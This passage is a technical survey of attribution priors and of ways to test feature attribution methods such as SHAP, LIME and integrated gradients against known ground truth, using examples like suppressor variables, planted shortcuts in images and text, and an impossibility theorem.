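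For text, annotators mark words instead. In *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, Jayaram and Allaway (2021) wanted a model to recognise whether a newspaper comment is for or against a topic. They had three crowd workers judge each comment's position and select the words that mattered most. Each worker took about 75 seconds per comment and was paid $0.28, so payments for the 558 training comments they annotated came to about $470. After checks, 519 comments remained, or 3.9% of the training set.

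Simple rules would not have reproduced the workers' choices. About 44% of the words they marked were very common ones such as "no" and "who", and they marked a word from the topic itself in only 51% of the comments. Using a reduced training set, Jayaram and Allaway replaced the workers' scores with tf-idf, a standard formula that favours words frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, and the average F1 score fell from 0.673 to 0.655. However, the model with no prior also scored 0.673, so the tf-idf prior made the predictions worse and the workers' marks did not improve them.

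The task design also influenced the prior. Workers had to select about 9% to 18% of the eligible words, so someone who thought a single phrase was enough to judge a long comment still had to mark more words.

Marking pixels takes more effort than marking words. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) warns that noise is a particular problem when the annotators are not experts. A noisy explanation can also have more varied effects than a wrong label because it carries more information.

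### Priors from a language model

A language model can score words without any annotators. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, from December 2025, uses one to help train a smaller model that sorts requests by what the user wants, because LIME and SHAP scores tend to highlight words that similar categories share. For example, highlighting "alarm" in a request to check an alarm does not help to distinguish it from a request to set one, but highlighting "check" does.

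The proposed method, Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP), gives the request to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, along with instructions and the full list of categories. It hides random sets of words, using 100 such variants per request, and records the probability p that the language model assigns to the correct category each time. A regression then finds the word scores α that best account for these probabilities:

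α = argmin [ Σᵢ (zᵢ − αᵀmᵢ)² + λ‖α‖² ], with zᵢ = −1/log pᵢ

Here mᵢ contains a 1 for each visible word and a 0 for each hidden one, and λ = 0.1 keeps the scores from growing too large. A word gets a high score if the correct category is more probable when the word is visible.

The hybrid version combines these scores with LIME scores from a large language model and integrated gradients from a smaller model trained on the same task, by taking either the average or the maximum for each word. The final model then trains with a penalty on the squared distance between this prior and its own integrated gradients.

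With natural logarithms, the formula gives a z of about 99 when p is 0.99, 9.5 when p is 0.9 and 0.4 when p is 0.1. A drop in p from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore counts about ten times as much in the regression as a drop from 0.9 to 0.1, although the second drop matters far more for the decision.

The paper measures accuracy on ordinary and deliberately altered requests, and how the model's confidence changes when the highlighted words are removed or kept alone. With five training examples per category, accuracy on ordinary requests rose from 75.6%, 74.0% and 88.0% on three datasets to 79.1%, 78.6% and 89.7%. But a prior made only from integrated gradients, with no input from Llama, reached 77.0%, 79.1% and 89.6%. The language model's knowledge therefore added little or no accuracy on the second and third datasets.

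The gains were larger on altered requests. With the full training data, accuracy on altered banking requests rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. But another language model wrote these requests by adding or swapping keywords identified by CAP's scores, so the test may favour models trained on those scores. The instructions for swapping keywords also require text that belongs to the new category, so the original label may no longer be correct.

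None of these checks compares the prior with words people would mark or uses a random prior as a control. They are evidence that the training method can help a small model, but not that the prior is true of the domain.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) makes a more direct comparison for credit risk, where language models' feature rankings, made without seeing any attributions, only partly matched those from SHAP or from a model's coefficients. This is a good reason not to use a language model's guess to explain a credit model, but weaker evidence against using it as a prior. The language model could be right that a feature matters for default even if the credit model ignores it.

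### Missing evidence, wide boxes and hidden confounders

Some training methods try to tolerate poor annotations. *DUE* (2024) describes one of them, RES, as a response to annotations that are inaccurate, incomplete and inconsistent. But a prior can also fail when every mark is exactly where the expert intended.

A prior can be wrong because it leaves out valid evidence. In everyday photographs, a person in the picture makes a bicycle more likely, and a classifier can benefit from this as long as people and bicycles keep appearing together. Rao and colleagues found an overall trade-off between accuracy and keeping attribution inside objects' bounding boxes, which they attribute partly to the loss of such context. Whether the person counts as valid evidence depends on how the classifier will be used. An expert may also leave out evidence they don't know about. *Explainable AI needs formalization*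 (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may use a real pattern that people have not yet discovered, which could lead an expert to reject a correct explanation.

Boxes often have the opposite fault of covering too much. Even the tightest box around a perfectly round lesion is about 21% normal tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used chest X-rays with boxes from several radiologists and permitted any area that at least one of them had boxed for the abnormality in question, which widens the region further. If three readers draw boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, each 3 pixels to the right of the last, the boxes together cover 160 pixels, but only 40 of these are in all three.

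The choice of penalty can limit the damage from boxes that include normal tissue. Faruqui and Dubey penalise the share of the strongest attribution that falls outside the boxes, and let the network concentrate on any part of the inside. A penalty that rewards filling the whole box would teach the network to use the normal tissue too. When Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, results got steadily worse with a penalty that rewarded filling the box, but hardly changed with one that rewarded only a high share of attribution inside it.

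Penalties of this sort don't help if a confounder is inside the permitted region, as in the earlier toy network that used an image-processing artifact in the heart region. A tighter mask may not solve this, because the confounder and the disease can overlap. For example, the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung can cross the same area as the collapse.

Other shortcuts, such as differences between hospitals in the film's overall contrast, sharpness or noise, have no location. To exclude them, the developer would need a different kind of prior, for example that a small change in contrast should not change the diagnosis.

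When expert readers disagree, every rule for combining their marks has drawbacks. A prior that permits every pixel marked by any reader gives full weight to the most generous one. Permitting only the pixels that all of them marked lets the strictest reader overrule the rest. Averaging counts every reader equally, but it treats a pixel marked by one reader in three as one-third relevant, which may not be what any of them believes.

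Knowledge can also be correct for only one population. Doctors commonly call an adult's heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. This rule is meant for films taken with the detector against the patient's chest. Bedridden patients usually have the detector behind their back, so the heart is farther from it and looks larger. Newborns normally have wider hearts relative to their chests. A prior based on the adult rule would encourage false alarms in both groups.

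### Suppressor variables

It seems safe to forbid a feature that has no relation to the outcome, but doing so can make a model much worse. Let y be the outcome and n be noise, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model sees two features:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

An expert who says that x₂ is unrelated to y is right, but the model x₁ − x₂ still predicts y exactly because x₂ cancels the noise in x₁. A feature that improves the prediction in this way is called a suppressor variable.

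Now suppose the developer follows the expert's advice and forbids x₂. The best remaining linear model has the form w·x₁, with a mean squared error of

E[(y − w(y + n))²] = (1 − w)² + w²

The error is smallest at w = ½, where it is 0.5. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so a true statement about x₂ has halved the improvement the model could have made.

In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can then judge a patient's blood pressure better if it is also given the patient's age, even though age alone doesn't help predict the disease. They suggest that lighting and weather can have the same effect in images.

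Common attribution methods assign importance to suppressors. If y = 1 and n = 2, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. These values correctly describe the model's arithmetic, but a user could easily read the −2 as evidence that a high x₂ makes y lower, which is false.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case with two classes, where the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best classifier satisfy

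w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

If c is 0.9 and s₁ is twice s₂, the suppressor has 1.8 times the weight of the informative feature. Methods that credit the suppressor include gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, common versions of SHAP, and tests that remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. Pattern does not credit it. It uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which for the model x₁ − x₂ above is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

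Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Otherwise, in their view, an expert cannot straightforwardly use attributions to judge whether a model is correct. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also made this association a prerequisite for importance.

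The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but less for someone who wants to know what the model depends on. If the sensor for x₂ fails and always reads 0, the output becomes y + n and the error rises from 0 to 1. An attribution of zero would hide this risk. x₂ belongs to the model ground truth. It also belongs to the domain ground truth if that includes features that are informative only in combination with others, but not if a feature must be informative on its own.

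There is still a good argument for leaving x₂ out. The model x₁ − x₂ works only because both features contain the same noise, which may no longer be true when the model is used. Suppose x₂ keeps its variance of 1 but its correlation with the noise in x₁ falls from 1 to ρ. The error of x₁ − x₂ is then 2 − 2ρ, while the error of ½x₁ stays at 0.5, so the model without x₂ is better whenever ρ is below 0.75. At ρ = 0, the model with x₂ has an error of 2, which is worse than always predicting 0.

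But some changes in the noise favour keeping x₂. If the noise doubles in size and both features still share it, x₁ − x₂ still makes no errors, while the error of ½x₁ rises to 1.25. The expert should therefore be asked whether the relation between the two features will hold in use, as well as whether x₂ is related to the outcome.

Suppressors cause trouble for expected signs as well. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

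G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no relation to who has it. If the reading is 130, however, the probability of diabetes is about 99% after 20 grams of carbohydrate and below 0.1% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. A doctor who insisted that carbohydrates must never lower the predicted risk would ruin this test.

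Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that measures how informative carbohydrates (C) would be about diabetes if someone set G to a given value instead of observing it. This method gives C no importance, which agrees with the doctor's causal knowledge. However, it requires a causal diagram, and a model that predicts diabetes from these measurements should still use C.

### Testing a prior before training

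A developer can look for many of these faults before training the model. The cheapest check is to have several people annotate the same examples independently and measure how well they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two annotators each mark 20% of the words at random, they will agree on 68% of the words, mostly by both leaving them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

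An observed agreement of 80% would then give a κ of only 0.375. Jayaram and Allaway measured word-level agreement among their crowd workers with a different score, which averaged 0.58. Low agreement is a reason to doubt the prior. Experts with the same training can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove the prior is true.

Blind re-annotation tests whether the marks depend on things the annotators should not have known. New annotators, or the same ones weeks later, mark the examples without seeing the earlier marks, the recorded diagnosis, the hospital or the model's attributions. Hiding the attributions matters because people may adapt their judgement to an incorrect explanation, as Haufe and colleagues warn.

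Jayaram and Allaway did part of this by asking workers to judge each comment's position before marking words. At least two workers disagreed with the recorded label for 74 training comments. After inspecting these comments, Jayaram and Allaway changed 35 of the labels and discarded the rest. The check therefore revealed errors in the labels as well as in the marks. But they ignored the marks of any worker who disagreed with the final label, which may have made the remaining annotations look more consistent than people's judgements were.

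Developers can use statistical tests to check a prior against outcomes in held-out data. They should test whether a feature predicts the outcome alone and whether it improves a prediction that already uses the other features. These tests can give different results, as with the suppressor x₂, which predicts nothing by itself but reduces the error from 0.5 to 0 when added to x₁. Interactions can produce the same pattern. If two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, neither predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it.

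For images, a developer can train a simple classifier on only the pixels outside the mask. If the classifier predicts the diagnosis on held-out films, those pixels contain either valid evidence or a shortcut, and an expert needs to find out which. If it fails, that is only weak evidence for the prior, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Similarly, in tables of measurements, a small sample can easily miss a real association, so to support a claim that a feature is irrelevant, the estimated association should be close to zero with a narrow margin of error.

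Repeating these tests separately at each site can expose shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, the metal token strongly predicts an enlarged heart in the pooled films. If every film at one hospital has the token and none at the other does, the token predicts nothing within either hospital, while heart size predicts the diagnosis in both. For a suppressor, the developer should also check whether its relation to the other features is the same at every site, since its benefit depends on that relation.

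A stable association may still be a shortcut, as with the tube for a collapsed lung. To recognise the shortcut, the developer needs to know that doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis.

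## How can an attribution method be checked against ground truth?

Once a prior has passed checks like these, a developer can compare it with a model's attributions. If the two disagree, the model or the attribution method may be at fault, so the developer also needs to test the method separately. To do this, the developer can apply the method to a model whose reliance on each feature is already known and check whether the attributions match.

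Researchers can check an attribution method against a known answer in three ways. They can generate artificial data from a known rule, plant a feature in real data that an accurate model has to use, or build a network that follows a rule they choose. Deletion and insertion tests don't require a known answer. They remove or add features in order of their attribution scores and record how the model's output changes.

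### Artificial data

In artificial data, the tester decides which features determine the label. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a typical benchmark, with 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes. Only five of the features matter. Each class c has a weight W_c,j for each of these, and an example belongs to the class with the highest weighted sum after the addition of a little noise. The benchmark takes the correct attribution of feature j to be

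|W_c,j (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σₗ |W_c,l (xₗ − x̄ₗ)|

where x̄ⱼ is the average of feature j and the sum covers the five features that matter. The other fifteen should receive zero. If two features have weights of 2 and 1 and are both one unit above average, while the other three are at their averages, the correct shares are two thirds and one third.

This ground truth describes the domain, and the trained network may have learned something else. *AGOP-IxG* reduces the problem by scoring explanations only for test examples that the network classified correctly, about 921 out of 1,000 in this benchmark. The DFKI catalogue relays a stricter recommendation to use only predictions that are both correct and confident. Under either rule, a network could still reach the right answer in a different way from the one the ground truth describes.

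The labels in this benchmark do not determine the weights. Adding 1 to every class's weight for the first feature would raise all three sums equally, so every example would keep its label. The formula would nevertheless give the first feature a different share. A network trained on the labels therefore cannot recover the particular weights used as ground truth in the formula. The designer of artificial data also has to decide whether a suppressor variable counts as important. A low score on such a benchmark is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the network or the attribution method caused the error.

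### Planted features

Planting a feature makes it more certain what the model uses, provided that nothing else in the data predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) guaranteed this using photographs of easily confused bird species. For each network, they took photographs of two species and replaced the species labels with coin flips, so the birds no longer carried any information about the label. Then they altered a known region of every picture with a positive label, by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark, and trained the network on the results.

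A network that doesn't use the alteration will get half of the pictures right on average. With 200 test pictures, the chance that it gets at least 95% right is below 1 in 10⁴³. A network that reaches this accuracy must therefore be using the altered region, and a correct attribution map should put nearly all of its attribution there.

The coin flips are essential. An earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and counted only attributions to the background as correct. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures and found that it was also accurate when given only the animal, so an attribution to the animal could have been correct too.

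Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested five attribution methods on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently put nearly all of the attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A uniform map would have put 40% there, so SHAP found part of the signal, but it placed almost a third of the attribution on pixels unrelated to the label.

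The methods also often found a watermark more easily than its absence. If a network recognises the negative class by the missing watermark, the correct attribution is still the region where the watermark would have been. An explanation of the X-ray classifier could therefore reveal the hospital's token on films that have it but miss the same shortcut on films that don't.

A test on language models found a similar difference. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one known edit, and tested whether SHAP ranked the edited features above random ones. The features were patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the language model's internal activity. The AUC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for removals, barely better than chance. The edit's effect was in the expected direction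 in only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals, so some of the error may not come from SHAP.

A planted feature may also be easier to find than a real shortcut. Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five networks with the same alteration at five levels of visibility. SHAP gave more attribution to the right region when a watermark was more visible, but the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. Developers most need help with shortcuts they cannot see themselves, so success with a highly visible watermark is weak evidence that a method would reveal a faint trace of a hospital's image processing.

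In practice, shortcuts usually compete with real evidence, so Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping each original label with probability r instead of flipping a coin. At r = 0.7, the bird alone allows an accuracy of at most 70%, while the alteration alone allows 100%. Starting from the 50% of a random guess, the alteration adds 50 percentage points if it is added before the bird and at least 30 if it is added after. The average is at least 40 of the 50 points gained in total, so by the logic of Shapley values the alteration should receive at least 80% of the attribution. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for other alterations. This mismatch is weaker evidence of error than the experiment with random labels, because the 80% is a share of accuracy over a whole data set, while SHAP divides up the output for one picture.

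For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a classifier with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight before combining them. Many researchers had treated such weights as attributions. Because the labels were random, the classifier must have relied on the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be because the network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before applying attention, so a high weight on a neighbouring word could carry information about the article.

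They also tested classifiers that first select a few words and then see only those words, and these found the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were the same for reasons unrelated to the label. The classifiers often selected useless articles along with useful ones. Their selections always contained enough information for the prediction, but a reader could not tell which selected words mattered.

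Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. The tester trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the planned attribution method highlights it. Other researchers have planted synthetic lesions in brain scans for the same purpose. The dry run is most useful when the planted feature resembles, in size, contrast and location, the shortcut that the real model is suspected of using. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which the tester first verifies that the model uses the planted words.

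### Networks that follow a known rule

A tester can remove the remaining doubt about what a network learned by setting its weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks of this kind. Each has matching artificial data and a single behaviour that might confuse an attribution method, so it works like a unit test in software engineering, which checks one small piece of a program.

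One example is a heart-rate reading of 0, which means the heart has stopped. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives this decisive reading an attribution of 0, just as it gives a black pixel an attribution of 0 when the baseline is black. A normal heart rate would be a better baseline.

Another network has features that add the same amount to the score of every class. The final softmax layer converts the scores to probabilities, which don't change when every score shifts by the same amount, so these features never affect the prediction. A method that explains the raw score of one class will still credit them, which is correct for the score but wrong for the probability. A test therefore has to specify which output the attributions should explain.

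Even a fully known network can have more than one correct attribution. Lee and colleagues describe a model in which a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, unless the patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose the effect on risk is −0.2·T·(1 − D), where T is 1 for a normal temperature and D is 1 if the patient took the drug. For a patient with T = D = 1, the effect is 0. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign −0.1 to the temperature and +0.1 to the drug. Removing only the temperature changes nothing, while removing only the drug lowers the output by 0.2. Both sets of numbers are correct for this network, so methods that compute one set will score lower on a benchmark based on the other.

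Unit tests are best at finding clear mistakes. Lee and colleagues, for example, found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one attribution method. But the tests use networks with hand-set weights, which are much simpler than trained networks, so passing them is only a minimum requirement.

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil et al., 2026) trains networks and then checks which rule each one has learned. Each network is given a grid of coloured shapes and a question, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one training set, every grid for a question like this also has red squares elsewhere, so a network has to use position to answer correctly. In the other, all the red squares are to the left of the circle, so a network can ignore the circle and count every red square.

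Both networks have the same architecture. The network trained on the second set had perfect accuracy on grids like those it was trained on, but only 49% on grids with the extra red squares. Its accuracy fell to 8% on questions with two reference objects that specified both colour and shape. It still correctly answered every question that did not involve position. This pattern is strong evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

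Belsare and colleagues then applied methods designed for models that combine images and text. A useful explanation should let a user tell the two networks apart. MultiViz put about 44% of its attribution on the correct objects for both networks. MultiSHAP put 61.6% on them for the network that used position and 68.9% for the one that used the shortcut, so a user who trusted the higher figure would have picked the wrong network.

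How serious this is depends on which grids are being explained. When there are no extra red squares, the shortcut network really does use the squares to the left of the circle, so a high share of attribution there is correct. The two networks should differ in how they use the circle and any extra squares. MultiSHAP also highlighted the extra squares for the network that used position. Belsare and colleagues count this as an error because these squares cannot affect the answer. Removing one would leave the answer unchanged, but moving it to the left of the circle would change the count, and the network has to check its position to know not to count it.

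Two more of the methods give a single number for how much a network combines the image with the question. One of them, EMAP, attributed about 60% of the shortcut network's performance to combining the two, which Belsare and colleagues regard as an illusion. But the network still has to match "red squares" in the question to the squares in the grid, so some of the combination is real. They also expected the number to rise as questions involved more reference objects. For the network that used position, it fell from 0.821 with one reference object to 0.673 with three under EMAP, and from 0.921 to 0.629 under InterSHAP. The expectation is reasonable, but a share of the total doesn't mathematically have to keep rising. The experiment is good evidence that current methods would not reliably alert a user to the shortcut, but weaker evidence of how wrong each individual score is.

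### A benchmark for regression

Most of these tests use classifiers. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that predict a quantity, here how many minutes late a flight will take off. The researchers sorted European flight records into six clusters and made 180,000 artificial flights by slightly changing 300 real ones from each cluster, so that others can use the benchmark without access to the original records. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict the delays.

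Their reference attributions come from a second model, which they call additive case-based reasoning. It predicts a delay by averaging the three most similar flights, using XGBoost's overall importance ωⱼ for each feature to decide which flights are similar. It then divides the prediction ŷ among the features:

φⱼ = ŷ · xⱼωⱼ / Σₗ xₗωₗ

If the predicted delay is 20 minutes and two equally weighted features have values of 3 and 1, their attributions are 15 and 5 minutes.

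Islam and colleagues scored the feature rankings from SHAP and LIME against this reference, with 1 being a perfect ranking. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.04 between flights. However, SHAP's overall top five features included all five of the reference's, while LIME's included three.

The larger problem is that the reference is another explanation, not ground truth. Its weights come from XGBoost, which may use a feature differently for different flights, but the reference applies the same weights to every flight. The formula also depends on units. Recording a feature in minutes instead of hours would multiply its xⱼ by 60 and change every attribution, even though decision trees work equally well with either unit. Islam and colleagues also drew the delays at random within each cluster's range, so no known rule connects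 the features to the exact delay. The two models made nearly identical predictions, but they may have reached them in different ways.

In another experiment, which did not use the reference, they multiplied the values of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features by factors of two to six and measured how much XGBoost's predictions changed. Changing SHAP's top five features moved the prediction by an average of 27.0%, compared with 16.0% for its bottom five. For LIME, the figures were 20.8% and 18.2%. This is better evidence that SHAP's ranking reflects the model, although a flight with six times its usual turnaround time may be unlike anything in the training data.

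### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion also test a ranking against the model's behaviour, and need only the model and an input. In deletion, the tester removes the feature with the highest score, then the next, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the ranking is right. Testers often summarise each test by the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

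The toy network 0.2h + 0.7t relies mostly on the hospital's token, t, and gives an enlarged heart, h, at Mount Sinai a score of 0.9. Deleting the token first lowers the score to 0.2 and then 0, while deleting the heart first lowers it to 0.7 and then 0. If the points are joined by straight lines and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.325 when the token is deleted first and 0.575 when the heart is deleted first. A smaller area means the feature deleted first is more important, so the test correctly ranks the token above the heart.

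The test can fail when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a network reports disease if it detects either the token or a trace of the hospital's image processing, and a film has both. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the output, so the test makes whichever feature is deleted first look useless, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If blacking out the heart in an X-ray lowers the model's score, the model may have relied on the heart, or the black region itself may have lowered the score. Filling the region with blurred or average tissue changes the result but doesn't show which replacement is right.

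Some researchers avoid the problem by retraining the model on data without the deleted features, but this tests whether the remaining data contain a substitute for those features, rather than whether the original model relied on them. If the original model relies on x₁, and a retrained model can do equally well with x₂, accuracy will not fall, and x₁ will wrongly appear not to have mattered to the original model.

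Artificial pictures allow cleaner deletions. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, in which the software can redraw a bird without its wings and leave no hole. They apply the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and define the importance of part j as

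gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Removing one part at a time measures the trained model's response, so the check remains valid if the model has learned a shortcut. Tests of nine widely used methods found "significant limitations" in current techniques. However, removing one part at a time has the same weakness as deletion, since two parts that can replace each other both get zero. It also gives each feature in the model x₁x₂ a value of 1 at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients with a zero baseline give one half. A benchmark that compares the sizes of these numbers, and not only their order, will favour methods that define contribution in the same way.

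### The impossibility theorem

Better benchmarks cannot remove every limit, because an attribution contains too little information to answer some of the questions people use it for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

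The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes within some distance of its current value. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes nearby values that lie outside the range in question.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

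Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all possible falling models, that the user says "falling", and let specificity be the lowest probability, over all possible rising models, that the user says "rising". Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can beat that trade-off.

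A credit score that depends only on income shows why. The applicant's income is 1, the baseline is 0, and we consider changes that keep income between 0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the scores of four models, and each model's score follows a straight line between the points listed.

| Model | Score at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Attribution of income | Effect of a small rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
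| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Lowers the score |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Raises the score |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. Models A, B and C have the same attribution, although each responds differently to a small rise in income. Model D has an attribution of zero but still responds to such a rise.

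The theorem therefore shows that two common inferences are invalid. We cannot infer from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to decide what to change. Nor can we infer from an attribution of zero that the model ignores small changes in the feature, so a zero attribution does not rule out that the model uses a shortcut. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

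Attribution methods can still answer some questions. For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the model's behaviour. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it depends only on the model near the input. The theorem also does not cover features with only two values, such as a token that is either present or absent. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, integrated gradients give the exact effect of resetting such a feature to its baseline. They may not give the exact effect when features interact, as in x₁x₂.

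The theorem is also about the worst case, since it requires a rule that works for every model in the family. Attribution methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the response and whether it was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The image result is less relevant to a radiologist than it may seem, because the features were single pixels and people read attribution maps by region.

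*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if they have one group of correlated features. To avoid this problem, it attributes the output to groups of features instead of single ones. SHAP divides credit between duplicated features, a related problem that matters for financial models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try random values of it and see whether the output changes by more than some amount ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the values lie within a distance δ, then n queries detect a real effect with a probability of at least

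1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten pixels of a watermark Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000.

A developer who knows about the hospital's token can test its effect without an attribution map, by erasing it from a few hundred films and comparing the scores. This direct test works only for a feature that somebody already suspects. Attribution maps are meant to reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and the developer can test whatever they highlight in the same way. But the experiments with planted features show that a map can highlight nothing suspicious even when a network depends entirely on a shortcut, which leaves the developer with nothing to test.

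## Does the content of the prior matter, or would any prior help?

Suppose the X-ray classifier makes fewer errors after training with heart masks. The penalty may have helped only by adding a constraint on the network, whatever the masks contained. The masks may have helped because they show where the heart is, which the developer could have taught the network without using attributions. Or the anatomical knowledge may have worked as intended, by moving the network's attributions to the right evidence. Comparing the classifier with an unguided network cannot separate these causes, because the two networks differ in all three ways at once.

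### Control priors and matched supervision

The developer can test whether the content matters by training another network with a random or deliberately wrong prior as a control, keeping everything else the same, including the way of choosing λ. If random masks help as much as heart masks, the anatomy in the heart masks did not contribute to the improvement. Weinberger and colleagues used this kind of control when they replaced their descriptions of genes with noise.

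The developer has to check how much correct information a "random" prior still contains. Swapping heart masks between patients is a weak control because the heart is in roughly the same part of every chest film, so a swapped mask is still mostly right. A rectangle at a random position would be a better test. The comparison also has to include the unguided network, because a wrong prior can reduce accuracy. If accuracy is 80% with the real prior, 75% with the wrong one and 80% with none, then the content matters but the real prior doesn't improve accuracy.

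A matched-supervision control trains another network with the same masks but doesn't penalize its attributions. For example, the developer could blank out everything except the heart in half of the training films. If this works as well as the attribution prior, the masks were useful but the attribution penalty was unnecessary.

These controls test different things. If accuracy at a new hospital were 70% with no prior, 73% with random masks, 76% with blanked-out films and 77% with the attribution prior, the 4-point gain over random masks would show how much the medical knowledge helped. For choosing a training method, the relevant figure would be the attribution penalty's gain of only 1 point over blanked-out films, which are a simpler use of the same masks.

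### A gene network and a randomised one

The graph penalty, which pushes interacting genes towards similar attributions, did better than its control. Erion and colleagues used it to predict how leukaemia cells respond to drugs. Each of the 30,816 examples paired the gene activity of one of 218 patients with one of 145 drugs, and the network predicted the concentration that kills half of the patient's tumour cells. They kept all of a patient's examples in the same part of the data, so the test measured predictions for new patients. The graph came from HumanBase, a public database of gene interactions. They first trained an ordinary network, then continued for five more passes through the data, alternating between the usual objective and the graph penalty.

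Across ten training runs with the penalty and ten without it, the penalty improved the test score (t = 3.59, p = 0.002). The control used a random graph with the same number of connections as the original. Ten networks trained with this random graph did not differ significantly from networks trained with no graph (t = 1.25, p = 0.23).

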